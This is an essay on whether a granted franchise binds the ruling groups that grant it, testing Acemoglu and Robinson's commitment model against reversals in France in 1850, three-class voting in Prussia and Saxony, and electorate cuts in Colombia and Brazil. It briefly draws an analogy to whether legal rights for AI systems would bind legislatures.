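# Disenfranchisement after the vote was granted, as a test of whether institutions can bind the people who make them

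## What a grant of the vote was supposed to guarantee

The franchise is the legal right to vote, or the group of people who hold it. For most of history that group was small. Before the Reform Act of 1832, less than 10 percent of British adults could vote. Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and by 1928 all adult women could vote as well. France, Germany and Sweden also moved, with interruptions, from a narrow male franchise to a wide one between 1848 and the years just after the First World War.

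Disenfranchisement means that people who held the vote lose it. A reversal is any such loss, whether a legislature repeals the right, officials stop enforcing it, or new rules exclude people who hold it. Reversals are common enough that Dharmapala (2024), in *Racial Restrictions on Voting*, found waves of restriction as well as extension across 131 mostly English-speaking jurisdictions.

These losses matter for a well-known theory in political economy, which holds that ruling groups gave the vote to the poor because it was a promise they could not easily break. If the theory is right, the vote is a rare rule that binds the people who made it, but it could not have bound rulers who were able to take it back whenever it suited them. Writers on AI policy now ask whether legal rights for AI systems would bind the legislatures that grant them, since a legislature could later take away a system's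 right to own property or sue for harm.

### The commitment problem

It seems strange for a rich minority to give the vote to the poor, who can vote for higher taxes on the rich once they are the majority. The rich of the time knew this. Lord Elcho, a British politician who fought the reform proposals of the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites feared revolution and had no smaller concession to offer that the crowd would believe. They limit this argument to class, and mostly attribute votes for women to a change in social attitudes.

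A commitment problem exists when people do not believe a promise because whoever made it will gain by breaking it once the pressure to keep it is gone. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) illustrates this with the English Peasants' Revolt of 1381.

In 1380 the government of Richard II, short of money for its wars, imposed the third poll tax in four years. The villagers of Fobbing in Essex threw out the tax collector in May 1381, and then the soldiers who followed him. By mid-June rebels from Essex and Kent were in London, where they burned the palace of the king's uncle and destroyed legal records. The king, who was fourteen, met the Essex men at Mile End on 14 June. They asked him to abolish villeinage (the legal bondage of a peasant to a lord), to let them work under free contracts and to fix rents at fourpence an acre. He agreed, and many went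 home. The next day the Kentish rebels demanded that he divide the Church's estates among the people, and he agreed to that too. A squire killed their leader, Wat Tyler, during the meeting. The king made one more promise, and the rest dispersed.

Richard kept none of these promises. He denied that he had approved of the rebels' actions, revoked the pardons he had granted, and toured the rebel counties while his officials executed the surviving leaders. He claimed that promises made under threat had no force in law. Whether or not he was sincere at Mile End, he had a reason to make promises while the crowd was in London and a reason to break them once it had left.

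Acemoglu and Robinson explain why the crowd believed him by arguing that people in revolt seldom know how far they can trust an offer, and that gambling on it may still look better than fighting on. This is sensible, but it weakens the theory somewhat. If crowds sometimes go home because of a promise that will lapse, an elite does not always have to offer them anything firmer.

Private traders face the same difficulty every day and mostly deal with it. A customer who takes goods now and promises to pay next month can sign a contract, which a court will enforce. He may also pay because he wants to buy from the same trader again. Or he can hand over a postdated cheque, which leaves the decision to collect the money with the trader, who wants it. Contracts between rulers and ruled fail because the ruler, who would break the contract, also enforces it. Repeated dealing works only if the ruler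 expects to need the crowd's goodwill again and cares enough about that future need. But the ruler can still do something like handing over the cheque, by giving the decision to the people who benefit from the promise.

### The vote as a commitment device

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a promise hard to break, or penalises breaking it, so that others can rely on it. To explain why the vote might be one, Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish two kinds of power. De jure power is allotted by law, as the vote is. De facto power is what a group can do regardless of the law. In their 2006 book they define it chiefly as force, meaning what one group can do to another with weapons or in the streets. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005) also ties it to wealth. The broad sense, which includes money, organisation, force and control of jobs and land, is more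 useful, because a landlord who can evict a tenant has power over him without using a weapon.

The peasants in London had a great deal of de facto power for a few days and almost no de jure power. De facto power of that kind fades as harvests improve, armies demobilise or strikers run out of savings. A crowd that understands this will use its few days of power to demand a change in who decides rather than a list of favours. Acemoglu and Robinson give an English example, taken from Douglass North and Barry Weingast. When Parliament deposed James II in 1688, it had a Dutch army on its side, but it could not expect the Dutch to come back every time a king misbehaved. So it secured regular parliaments and control over taxation while it could. In 1839 the Chartist J. R. Stephens, who campaigned for votes for British working men, linked the vote to daily life by calling universal suffrage "a knife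 and fork question".

Their 2000 paper turns the argument into a small model. In each period the country is in crisis with probability *q* and otherwise calm. The poor can hope to gain by revolt only in a crisis. An elite that holds all the power sets taxes at zero in calm periods. In a crisis it can tax income and pay out a transfer, but only up to a certain rate, because above it people move their capital into uses that the state cannot tax.

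Write *T* for what a poor person gains, net, from the largest possible transfer, and *β* for the weight people give to the next period compared with this one. Under elite rule the poor can expect *T* now and again in each later crisis, which is worth

*T* × (1 + *βq* / (1 − *β*)).

If they have the vote and keep it, they set the tax themselves in calm and crisis alike. That is worth

*T* / (1 − *β*).

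Suppose that a crisis comes one year in ten (*q* = 0.1) and that people value next year at nine-tenths of this one (*β* = 0.9). The elite's best offer is then worth 1.9 years of transfers, and the vote is worth ten years of them. A crowd that expects a revolution to be worth something between those figures will refuse the offer and accept the vote.

The gap closes as *q* rises. A crowd that could threaten revolt every year would not need the vote, because the elite would have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century without a real transfer of power, while Britain and France, which had weaker labour movements, extended the franchise. On this account, the vote is worth most to people who will soon be weak, who are also the people least able to defend it.

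### Two readings of "hard to take back"

The figure of ten years rests on the assumption that the poor never lose the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson state this assumption in the 2000 paper, writing that voting rights, once extended, "cannot be rescinded". In a footnote on the same page they withdraw most of this claim, conceding that coups happen but arguing that once parties have formed it is "relatively costly" for any group to shut the others out. In the 2006 book they call democracy difficult, though not impossible, to reverse, and they give a chapter to coups.

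The claim has two readings. One is that a granted vote is permanent. The other is that a ruling group can take it back, but that doing so is harder than dropping a promise about taxes or wages. Later writers use both. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) wrote that voting rights are "hard to take back". In a later version of the paper, Aidt and Jensen (2014) built a model in which an extension of the vote transfers power "permanently". Both versions also report evidence that the threat of revolution pushed European elites into reform. That evidence concerns why elites granted the vote and doesn't show how well those grants lasted.

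Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 paper contains a clear counterexample to the reading that the vote, once granted, cannot be taken away. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, after a revolution that February, and disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850. The reading is therefore false as history, and Acemoglu and Robinson do not defend it as such, but it keeps their model simple.

The same illustrative numbers suggest that the theory can do without an irrevocable vote, provided the vote lasts a good deal longer than a policy would. Suppose the elite has a one-in-ten chance each year of cancelling the vote for good, after which the poor get nothing. The vote is then worth about 5.3 years of transfers instead of ten. That is still far more than the 1.9 the promise is worth, although a crowd that expected the equivalent of seven from a revolution would now fight. The yearly chance of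 cancellation has to come close to one in two before the vote is worth no more than the promise. A fixed yearly chance is a crude assumption, since elites choose when to cancel.

Evidence against the cost reading is harder to specify, because the reading compares the vote with other concessions, and the loss of a franchise alone does not refute it. A franchise that was removed as quickly as the tax or wage concessions of the same period, and with as little trouble for the people who removed it, would count against the reading. So would a vote that lasted only while something else held it up, such as a foreign army or a standing threat of revolt, because the vote itself would have added no protection.

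Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why the vote is hard to take back once granted. People invest in a political system once they have a place in it. After the 1867 reform, the British Conservatives and Liberals built clubs and national networks of organisers to reach the new voters, and these would have lost their value if elections stopped. Parties and trade unions also make it easier to gather a crowd a second time, and a majority in government may gain some control over the army. If these are the reasons, new voters who have had no time to organise should be easier to disenfranchise than voters with parties, elected officials and years of practice. Cases in which an elite easily disenfranchised well-organised voters would therefore count against the theory.

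The claim cannot be tested if every later loss of the vote can be explained by saying that power had never really changed hands. In 1905 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, facing strikes and mutiny, conceded an elected assembly, the Duma, and in 1907 his government changed the electoral law to exclude large numbers of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson explain this lapse in that way, and they have a case, because the tsar could dissolve the Duma and he alone appointed ministers. But whether power changed hands has to be judged by the powers that voters held in law on the day of the grant.

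### Three ways to undo a grant

The plainest way to take the vote away is open repeal, in which a ruler or legislature changes the law so that people who could vote no longer can, as in France in 1850. The change is public and has a date, so it is easy to count.

Violence and selective rules exclude voters without repealing the original grant. Armed groups keep voters from the polls and officials decline to protect them, or the legislature adds a requirement, such as a tax or a reading test, that is neutral in wording but in practice falls on one group. White Southerners used these methods against Black men after Reconstruction, the period following the Civil War when the federal government extended the vote to them. A search only for statutes that name a race would miss much of this, so Dharmapala also codes some formally neutral rules as racial restrictions where their purpose was clear.

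The remaining method is to control how people vote without taking the vote away. After 1870 German men over 25 had the vote, but in the countryside landlords controlled how they used it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue more generally, in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, that an elite that loses de jure power has an incentive to put more resources into de facto power, and that this can offset the loss partly or completely. They call the result a captured democracy, in which people keep the vote but policy still serves the old elite.

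Capture is a problem for the theory even if the cost reading is correct and no ruling group ever finds it worthwhile to take the vote back. The vote could still be a worthless commitment if the elite can decide what voters do with it. Acemoglu and Robinson remark in their 2006 book that citizens might expect the elite to corrupt the parties, or to use its hold on the economy to limit what a democracy can do, and might therefore revolt even when offered universal suffrage. They set the possibility aside to keep the analysis manageable. In their model, repeal shortens the run of years in which the poor receive *T*, while capture reduces *T* itself, perhaps to nothing, without any change in the electoral law.

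## When it pays a ruling group to take the vote back

A ruling group that has extended the franchise pays the taxes that the new voters choose, so it usually has something to gain from taking the vote back. Whether it tries depends on how much it would lose in the attempt. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model leaves out this possibility by making the vote permanent. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2001) includes it as a coup, in which the rich seize power and rule alone again. Legislators who strike some voters off the rolls do something milder but face a similar choice, weighing what they would gain against the unrest or retaliation the law would provoke.

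### The coup condition

In the model, the rich and the poor each act as one player. Each year begins in either normal conditions or a recession. If the country is a democracy, the poor majority sets a tax on income and shares out the proceeds. After seeing the tax, the rich decide whether to mount a coup. A coup always succeeds if enough of them join, but the turmoil destroys part of everyone's income for that year. The rich then cancel the tax.

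Treating the rich as one player needs defending, since each of them would rather leave the danger of a coup to the others. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that coup leaders reward the people who help them. Landowners who backed the coups in Venezuela in 1948, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973 got their land back. The model also has no army, although armies usually carry out coups. *Our Argument*, a chapter of Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book, describes an elite that sponsors a coup when the military is on its side. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) treats a strong army as itself a threat to a new democracy until somebody reforms it.

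The rich mount a coup when

tax saved this year + value of the tax-free years to come > income that the coup destroys.

An illustrative example shows how much turns on the middle term. Suppose the vote costs the rich 2 a year in tax, and that they value next year at nine-tenths of this one (a discount factor of 0.9). If they could cancel the vote for good, they would gain 2 this year, the equivalent of 1.8 next year, 1.62 the year after, and so on. That adds up to

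2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

A coup that costs 25 does not pay, and one that costs 15 does.

This assumes that the new regime lasts forever. Suppose instead that it survives each year with probability 0.8. Revocation is then worth

2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 7.1,

and even a coup that costs 15 is a bad bargain. The rich have to judge how long their own rule would last, much as the crowd had to judge how long the vote would last.

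In the 2001 model, a recession ends the restored regime. The poor can then threaten revolution, and the rich have to extend the vote again if a temporary transfer will not satisfy them. A survival rate of 0.8 therefore represents a country that has a recession one year in five.

### What raises the temptation

Recessions make coups cheaper, because the turmoil of a coup destroys a share of income and there is less income to destroy in a recession. Suppose, again for illustration, that the rich earn 30 in a normal year and that a coup wipes out 30 percent of a year's income. In a normal year the coup costs them 9 and saves them tax worth 7.1, so they leave the vote in place. A recession that cuts incomes by 30 percent lowers the cost to 6.3. The tax they save that year also falls, from 2 to 1.4, but the tax they save in later years is still worth about 5.1. The total gain is then 6.5, slightly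 more than the coup costs.

Voters can prevent the coup because they set the tax before the rich decide whether to stage it. If they cut the tax that year from 1.4 to 1.1, the gain from a coup drops to about 6.2 and it no longer pays. Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy semi-consolidated when it survives only because voters accept a lower tax in bad years. In a fully consolidated democracy, a coup would not pay even if the poor set their preferred tax during a recession.

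In an unconsolidated democracy, no concession by voters is enough to prevent a coup. If the recession cut incomes by 60 percent, the coup would cost only 3.6, and the tax-free years after it would be worth more than that, even if voters temporarily dropped the tax to zero. The country then swings between regimes. Argentina made universal male suffrage effective in 1912, and coups ended democratic rule there in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Voters who expect a coup have no reason to be moderate, so they set the tax they like best while they still have the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why some Latin American governments redistributed heavily and fell quickly.

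The rich would not need a coup if the poor could credibly promise to keep taxes low after a recession as well as during it. But the threat of a coup ends with the recession, and the majority will then vote to restore the old tax. Like the peasants of 1381, the rich are strong only briefly, so they use that time to change who sets taxes.

Each opportunity to revoke the vote is more tempting when recessions are deep and rare. With a recession one year in ten instead of one in five, the restored regime lasts longer, and revocation in the example is worth about 10.5 instead of 7.1. Rare recessions also provide fewer opportunities, however, and Acemoglu and Robinson leave the net effect open. They cite work by Mark Gasiorowski and by Adam Przeworski and colleagues which found that recessions make coups significantly more likely. This supports their prediction but not necessarily the reason behind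 it, since a recession can also discredit a government or leave soldiers unpaid.

Inequality gives the rich more to gain from taking the vote back. If everyone owned the same amount, the typical voter would gain nothing from redistribution and would set the tax at zero. The further the poor fall behind, the higher the tax they want. If the tax in the example rises from 2 to 4, the value of revocation doubles. Inequality also makes revolution more attractive, so unequal countries should both gain and lose the vote more often, unless the rich fear the poor so much that they use force and never grant it. The relevant inequality is between the groups that compete for power. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that where those groups are races or religions, it may not show up in standard measures of income inequality.

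The evidence on inequality is mixed at best. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined each transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution in just over half. Some other process must explain the rest. If the rich in those countries never gave way to the poor, there is less reason to expect them to want the vote back for the reason in the model.

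A ruling group's hostility to a wide franchise depends on the kind of wealth it holds as well as the amount. Acemoglu and Robinson expect landowners to be more hostile than factory owners, for three reasons. Land is easier to tax than machines or skills. Turmoil does less harm to a landowner than to a manufacturer, who depends on cooperation at work and on trade. Landowners are also more likely to rely on coerced labour, which suits farming better than industry and which a majority with the vote would abolish.

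Voters may make their right to vote more secure by spreading property more evenly, since voters in a more equal country want less redistribution later. Schools and land reform can do this, and Acemoglu and Robinson cite Costa Rica after 1948 as a case where they seem to have helped. But landowners who expect land reform have a reason to act before it takes effect. The desire to stop land reform was one motive for the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. After the Chilean coup, 43 percent of the land that Salvador Allende's government had expropriated went back to its former owners or otherwise left the reform.

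The rich also have less reason to take back a vote that does them little harm. In Colombia, the two traditional parties kept left-wing parties out by manipulating the electoral rules, and the country's democracy was among the most durable in Latin America. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote electoral rules that gave rural areas more than their share of seats, and Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why democracy later took hold so smoothly. They add that if the rich keep too much power, the vote does little for the majority and the threat of revolt returns.

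### The regress objection

The argument depends entirely on the cost of a coup, which so far has been assumed rather than explained. An elite that can break a promise of transfers can presumably take back the vote too. Adding another institution to guard the vote, such as a constitution, only raises the same question again, since the elite could break that as well.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a permanent constitutional ceiling on taxes could prevent coups in an unconsolidated democracy, and the poor would be better off with it. Their real-world example is the United States, where the constitution kept the federal government from using income taxes until it was amended in 1913. They concede that a ceiling helps only as far as people expect it to last, and they leave what would make it last to future research. A supermajority rule for amendments is one candidate.

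An elite can break a promise of transfers by doing nothing, but it has to act in public to revoke the vote, often against a government that the voters chose. This gives the vote some protection, but the protection is weak where the elite still controls the legislature and can revoke the vote by passing a law.

Acemoglu and Robinson rely mainly on people's investments in parties and unions, and their 2001 paper formalizes that argument. Some investments pay better under democracy, such as those in export industries that would lose trade after a coup, or in long-term projects that need protection against confiscation. Expectations about whether democracy will last can therefore be self-fulfilling. If people expect it to last, they make more of these investments, so a coup would destroy more and democracy does last. If they expect it to fail, they invest less, so a coup would destroy less and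 is harder to deter.

This answers the regress because it needs no further institution to protect the vote, but it makes the vote only as strong as people's confidence in it. Some evidence fits the idea that early involvement protects a democracy. Shirah (2013), in the unpublished paper *Authoritarian Backsliding in New Democracies*, followed 74 democracies that began after 1975 and concluded that broad electoral competition early on may make later cuts in political rights less likely. He could not rule out that sturdier democracies allow more competition to begin with.

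In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler falls only if both groups resist, and each group loses something by resisting. So the ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other, which then does not resist. A constitution helps by settling in advance which acts both groups will treat as grounds for resistance. The ruler obeys it for fear of uniting them, so no higher authority has to enforce it.

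*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) examines a related coordination problem. Each citizen knows how badly the government has treated her, but not whether enough other people are angry for a protest to succeed. An electoral calendar with known rules solves part of this problem. If the ruler suspends an election or rigs it blatantly, everyone sees it at the same time and knows that everyone else has seen it. Without such a signal, people have only their private grievances to go on. In an earlier draft, Fearon (2006) argued that when those grievances are a poor guide to what the ruler has done, rebellion can be a threat only if some wasteful rebellions occur.

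These two arguments explain why the vote might be safer than a promise about wages or taxes. A transfer can shrink a little each year, and people will disagree about whether the ruler broke his word, but a cancelled election leaves much less room for disagreement. This protection depends on other people being willing to act, so it is weakest for a group that the rest of the electorate would be glad to exclude. In Weingast's terms, the ruler can take from that group and buy the support of another.

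Fearon's signal fails in a narrower case. If a legislature disqualifies a tenth of the voters, the election still takes place on the usual day, and most citizens notice nothing new at the polls. Voters usually seem to lose rights this way, while elections continue. Among the new democracies in his sample, Shirah counted 21 returns to dictatorship and 80 years in which a country's political rights score worsened. The scores come from the annual ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation, and also fall because of fraud or corruption, so the 80 years are not a count of disenfranchisements. Still, a theory in which the only reversal is a coup leaves out most of these events.

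Rulers may also keep elections because elections benefit them. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) contains a model in which rival elites hold elections because they are the best available way of sharing power, even with no redistribution, no means of commitment and no threat of rebellion from citizens. This explains why rulers might keep elections when nothing binds them to do so, but it does little to explain why they would let the poor keep the vote, since elites could share power just as well through elections in which only the propertied voted, as in Britain before 1832.

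In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson took up the regress in its most general form, asking why people with power obey constitutional limits at all. A text cannot enforce itself, and a court without troops cannot enforce it either. Levinson's explanation was political. People who disagree about policy still gain from settled rules, parties that expect to lose office one day want limits on whoever holds it, and groups that have built their plans around an arrangement will defend it. On this account, the regress stops when enough powerful people would lose by a breach, and a constitution may have no force when they would not.

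I think this is the best of the answers, but it weakens the theory of the vote as a commitment. The vote binds a ruling group only while certain conditions hold, and granting it does not create all of them.

### What the cases can check

Before a ruling group tries to take back the vote, its likely losses are hard to judge, and afterwards anyone can say that they must have been small. A fair test therefore has to estimate them from evidence that predates the attempt, such as the state of the economy, how well the voters had organised, and who controlled the troops and the police. Given this evidence, the theory and the replies to the regress objection lead to several predictions.

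- Reversals should come when removing the vote is cheap. That means during a deep recession or a political crisis, or soon after an army, a foreign government or a mobilised crowd has stopped protecting the voters. A reversal in calm and prosperous years, with those protectors still in place, would count against the theory.
- Reversals should also follow a rise in the stakes. The gap between the elite and the new voters should be wide, and the voters should be close to winning higher taxes, land reform or better terms for labour.
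- Landowners should take the vote back more often than industrialists, particularly where they depend on workers who cannot easily leave.
- Voters with parties, unions and years of practice should keep the vote longer than people who have just received it.
- If citizens protect the vote by acting together, rulers should avoid an open breach. They should choose targets whom other voters will not defend, and rules that leave the election date alone. Open repeal against a large part of the electorate should be rare and should meet resistance.
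- A ruling group should act only if it expects the exclusion to last. Reversals should be short where the excluded can soon threaten revolt again, and long where they cannot.
- An elite that already gets the policies it wants, through a strong upper house or, as Acemoglu (2015), in *Persistence and Dysfunctional Democracies*, describes, by spending on de facto power, should not bother with repeal.

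## Laws that cut the electorate in Europe and Latin America

Laws and decrees that openly cut back the vote are the most direct evidence on whether it binds a ruling group. France, Prussia, Saxony, Hungary, Colombia, Brazil and Peru all had one between 1849 and 1922. Hardly any named the people they were meant to exclude. They set rules about where a man had lived, what income he could prove, whether he could read, or how much his ballot counted. The type of rule affected how many people lost out, who they were, and for how long.

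### France, 1850

Before the revolution of February 1848, 246,000 men could vote in France. The provisional government then gave the vote to every Frenchman aged 21 or over who had lived in his commune for six months. That raised the number above nine million (Bateman 2012, *Redefining the Nation*). The constitution adopted that November prohibited any property requirement for voting.

Conservatives won the general election of 1849 but were alarmed when voters elected two radical deputies the following spring. In May 1850 the interior minister, Pierre Jules Baroche, presented a bill to the National Assembly to cut the electorate. The British weekly The Spectator summarised his reasons, the first of which was that political uncertainty harmed commerce. Adolphe Thiers, a conservative leader, said the law was aimed at the "vile multitude".

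The constitution did not allow a property requirement, so the conservatives introduced a residence requirement. Under the law of 31 May 1850, a voter had to have lived in the same commune or canton for three years. He normally proved this with an entry on the roll of the personal tax or of the labour dues for local roads. A grown son who lived at home needed a declaration from his parents, and a servant or workman who lodged with his employer needed one from the employer. Officials and clergymen were exempt. The law also added offences against public authority, religion and the 1848 law on associations to the list of convictions that cost a man his vote, so a political organiser who met the residence requirement could still be disenfranchised.

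*Statistique électorale de la France de 1815 à 1877*, published in a Paris statistical journal in 1881, gives 9,936,004 registered voters before the law and 6,709,540 after it, a cut of about 3.2 million, or 32 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson use a somewhat lower figure, 2.8 million. The true number is uncertain. Girollet, in *La délimitation de la citoyenneté en Côte-d'Or*, could not authenticate the figure for even a single department because the surviving tables allowed too few cross-checks, and she found signs that officials may have manipulated the statistics.

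Where the law removed voters is clearer than how many it removed. Bateman reports that the electorate fell by 56 percent in Paris and 80 percent in the northern industrial city of Lille. Girollet puts the loss at no more than 15 percent in the mostly rural Côte-d'Or. Poor peasants who stayed in their villages usually kept the vote, while better-paid workmen who moved for jobs lost it. The law therefore divided the poor, whom the model treats as one player.

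No general election ever took place under these rules. President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte had supported the law in 1850, but the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term and he wanted to change it. In November 1851 he asked the Assembly to restore the wider vote. His message appears in English in Dickens Journals Online, an archive of the periodicals Charles Dickens edited. He complained that nobody had foreseen the loss of three million voters, two-thirds of them "peaceful inhabitants of the country". He also pointed out that a president needed at least two million votes to win outright. That was a fifth of the old electorate of ten million, but well over a quarter of the new one of seven million. If no candidate reached the figure, the Assembly would choose the president itself.

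The bill failed by 355 votes to 348. According to The Spectator, its supporters were an odd mixture of Bonapartists, left-wing deputies who otherwise opposed the president, and conservatives who did not want to drive him to desperation. Less than three weeks later, on 2 December, the president overthrew the Assembly and called a plebiscite by universal suffrage. About 7.5 million men voted yes and 640,000 no, according to *Les élections législatives sous le Second Empire* (2022), an article in the magazine Napoléon III. A decree of February 1852 brought back the six-month rule, so the cut had lasted less than two years.

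*Statistique électorale* blames the law for much of the public's disaffection with the Assembly, and says this disaffection made the coup possible. That judgement was made thirty years later, and Louis-Napoleon's expiring term gave him reason enough for a coup. Still, he must have thought the promise valuable, since he made it while seizing power.

The theory explains the timing of the law well. The army had crushed a workers' rising in Paris in June 1848, so the crowd that had won the vote was no longer dangerous, but radicals were starting to win seats. The theory explains the law's failure less well. In the model the rich act together, but in France a rival for power found it useful to give the excluded men their votes back. The restored vote was worth less than the one they had lost, because the Second Empire held elections with little real competition for a legislature of only 261 members.

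The 1870s provide more interesting evidence that politicians leave the vote alone when they expect attacking it to hurt them. French monarchists won a landslide in 1871, and that spring the army destroyed the Paris Commune, the capital's radical government. The conservatives had both a motive and an opportunity to restrict the electorate, yet they took the national vote only from soldiers on active service. In 1874 they tightened the rules for municipal elections in the spirit of the 1850 law, but the law of 1875 kept the residence requirement for electing deputies at six months. Bateman argues that universal male suffrage had by then become part of what it meant to be French, and that politicians expected to suffer for attacking it. This may well be right, although the conservatives also had less to fear from rural voters than in 1850, since those voters had just elected a monarchist majority.

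### Prussia and Saxony

The king of Prussia cut the voting power of the poor without removing anyone from the rolls. After the Berlin rising of March 1848, he had allowed elections in which nearly all men could vote. His troops were back in the city by November, and on 30 May 1849, while his army was putting down the last risings of the revolution, he decreed a new electoral system.

Officials in each Prussian district ranked the voters by the tax they paid and divided them into three classes, so that each class paid a third of the total. Each class then chose a third of the electors, who chose the deputies, and voting was public. In 1849 the top class had about 5 percent of voters and the bottom class about 83 percent, so a vote in the first class weighed nearly eighteen times as much as a vote in the third. The system lasted until the revolution of 1918. The king introduced it as soon as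 the crowd had lost its power, which fits the theory closely.

Saxony, Germany's third-largest state, copied the three classes almost half a century later. Its case is harder for the theory, because nobody in Saxony had extended the vote to workers as a promise. The law of 1868 gave the vote for the state parliament, the Landtag, to men who paid at least three marks a year in tax, which few workers did. But a tax reform in 1879, inflation and higher wages lifted many skilled workers and miners above this threshold. Retallack, in *Mapping the Red Threat* (2016), quotes a regional governor who complained in 1879 that "we've practically arrived at the universal suffrage". The electorate grew from about 245,000 in 1869 to 536,000 in 1895, or from 10 to 14 percent of the population.

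Many of the new voters supported the Social Democrats, the socialist workers' party. The other parties first responded with smaller measures. In 1886 they raised the voting age for village councils from 21 to 25 and the residence requirement from one year to two. In 1889 Leipzig's chief statistician, Ernst Hasse, drew up new Landtag districts for the growing city. He sorted past voters into those "loyal to the Reich" and the rest, and packed the working-class suburbs into one district. In 1893 and 1895 the Social Democrats won that district by more than two thousand votes and lost the three others that held elections.

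By 1895 the Social Democrats held fourteen of the 82 seats in the Saxon Landtag, and in March 1896 the government, the Conservatives and the National Liberals replaced the equal vote with a three-class one. *What Is to Be Done?*, an article by Retallack, quotes a liberal critic of Prussian officials who summed up the thinking of non-socialist voters as "We could be more liberal if we had no social democrats."

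Voters in each class now chose delegates, and the delegates chose the deputy. The delegates of the two upper classes always outvoted those of the third. Saxony elected a third of the Landtag every two years for six-year terms, and in the six elections from 1897 to 1907 the Social Democrats won one seat. The last Social Democrats elected under the old law left in 1901, and the party had no deputies for the next four years.

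All Saxon men over 25 had an equal vote in elections to the Reichstag, the national parliament, so those elections show how much of this was due to the law. According to Retallack's *Antisocialism and Electoral Politics in Regional Perspective* (1992), the Social Democrats won 59 percent of the Saxon vote and 22 of the state's 23 seats in 1903. The Landtag, the state parliament, had no Social Democrats that year.

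This discrepancy was embarrassing, and it split the parties that had passed the law. The 1896 system had mostly benefited the Conservatives and rural districts. Business groups and many National Liberals wanted fairer districts, and after 1905 workers demonstrated. In May 1909 the Landtag replaced the classes with a plural vote. Every voter had one ballot and could gain up to three more through income, property, education or age. A man who earned over 2,800 marks a year had four ballots. *Saxon Electoral Law of 5 May 1909*, a translated excerpt in the online supplement to Retallack's book *Red Saxony*, shows that a school certificate entitling its holder to shorter military service also counted towards extra ballots.

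Officials had estimated the effects of the new rules in advance. The head of the statistical office, Eugen Würzburger, expected about 104,000 men to have four ballots each and 393,000 to have one, so the smaller group would cast more ballots than the larger. He thought that over 80 percent of the one-ballot men would vote Social Democrat, compared with 10 percent or fewer of the four-ballot men.

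*Expected Support for Social Democracy, by Number of Ballots Awarded, 1909*, another page of the same supplement, gives his estimates, which were fairly accurate. In the autumn of 1909 the Social Democrats had 53.8 percent of the voters but 38.7 percent of the ballots, so other voters cast nearly twice as many ballots each on average. The government had hoped to hold the Social Democrats to about 15 of the 91 seats, but they won 25. The plural vote lasted until 1918.

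Saxony counts against two of the theory's predictions. The economy was growing in 1896, and there was no political crisis. The voters who lost most of their power in the state under the law belonged to one of the best-organised workers' parties in Europe, with deputies, newspapers and decades of experience. They may have lost it partly because they still had the Reichstag vote and a legal party, and would have put both at risk by revolting. The party's organisation did help to undo the law, but only partly and after thirteen years.

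### Colombia, Brazil and Peru

Latin American electorates also shrank, sometimes perhaps by accident, though the three cases here were deliberate. Early constitutions in the region often gave the vote to the *vecino*, an established member of the local community. Przeworski, in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), suggests that legislators later cut some electorates inadvertently when they replaced this loose standard with a uniform legal one.

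Colombia, then called New Granada, adopted universal male suffrage in its constitution of 1853. Urban artisans, organized in political clubs, supported the governing Liberals. In 1854 the artisans backed a military coup, and the elites of both main parties united to defeat it. Two years later the Conservative candidate won the presidency under the new franchise, so many Liberals lost their enthusiasm for it.

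Colombia's constitution of 1863 left voting rules to the individual states, and several of them brought back literacy or property requirements. The centralising constitution of 1886 limited the vote for the national lower house to men who could read and write or who had a certain income or property. Poorer men could still vote for municipal councils. Universal male suffrage returned in 1936. Those who had protected the vote were certainly weaker by the time of these cuts, but it is hard to attribute the cuts to a single defeat because they came state by state over more than twenty years.

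Brazil's cut was by far the largest of the seven. Its constitution of 1824 required an income of 100 milréis a year, which the government raised to 200 in 1846. Inflation made this requirement easy to meet. Przeworski cites the historian Richard Graham, who found that everyone except beggars and vagabonds, even servants, earned enough. By the 1870s about 1.1 million men were on the rolls in a country of some ten million people. They voted only in the first stage of an indirect election, choosing about twenty thousand electors, who chose the deputies.

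Brazil's Liberal prime minister, José Antônio Saraiva, got a new electoral law through parliament in January 1881. It replaced two-stage elections with a direct vote for deputies by all qualified voters. The law kept the income requirement at 200 milréis but required written proof, which most labourers and small tenants could not produce. From 1882 new voters also had to be able to read and write. The first register under the law contained about 145,000 names, a fall of almost 90 percent.

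The immediate damage therefore came from a change in the paperwork, while the sum stayed the same. The law's supporters could also call it an extension, since seven times as many men now chose deputies directly.

Slavery was ending in these years. Parliament freed the newborn children of slaves in 1871 and abolished slavery altogether in 1888. Some politicians may have wanted to keep former slaves from voting. Elections had also become expensive, because party bosses had to transport, feed and protect the men whose votes they wanted. *Suffrage and Voting Secrecy in General Elections* (Przeworski, 2010) quotes Graham's remark about free Afro-Brazilians that "their vote was allowed because the results could be manipulated". If Graham is right, the landowners cut the electorate because the votes they controlled had become too expensive. The poor had not won power over taxes through the vote,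 so the landowners had no transfer of power to reverse.

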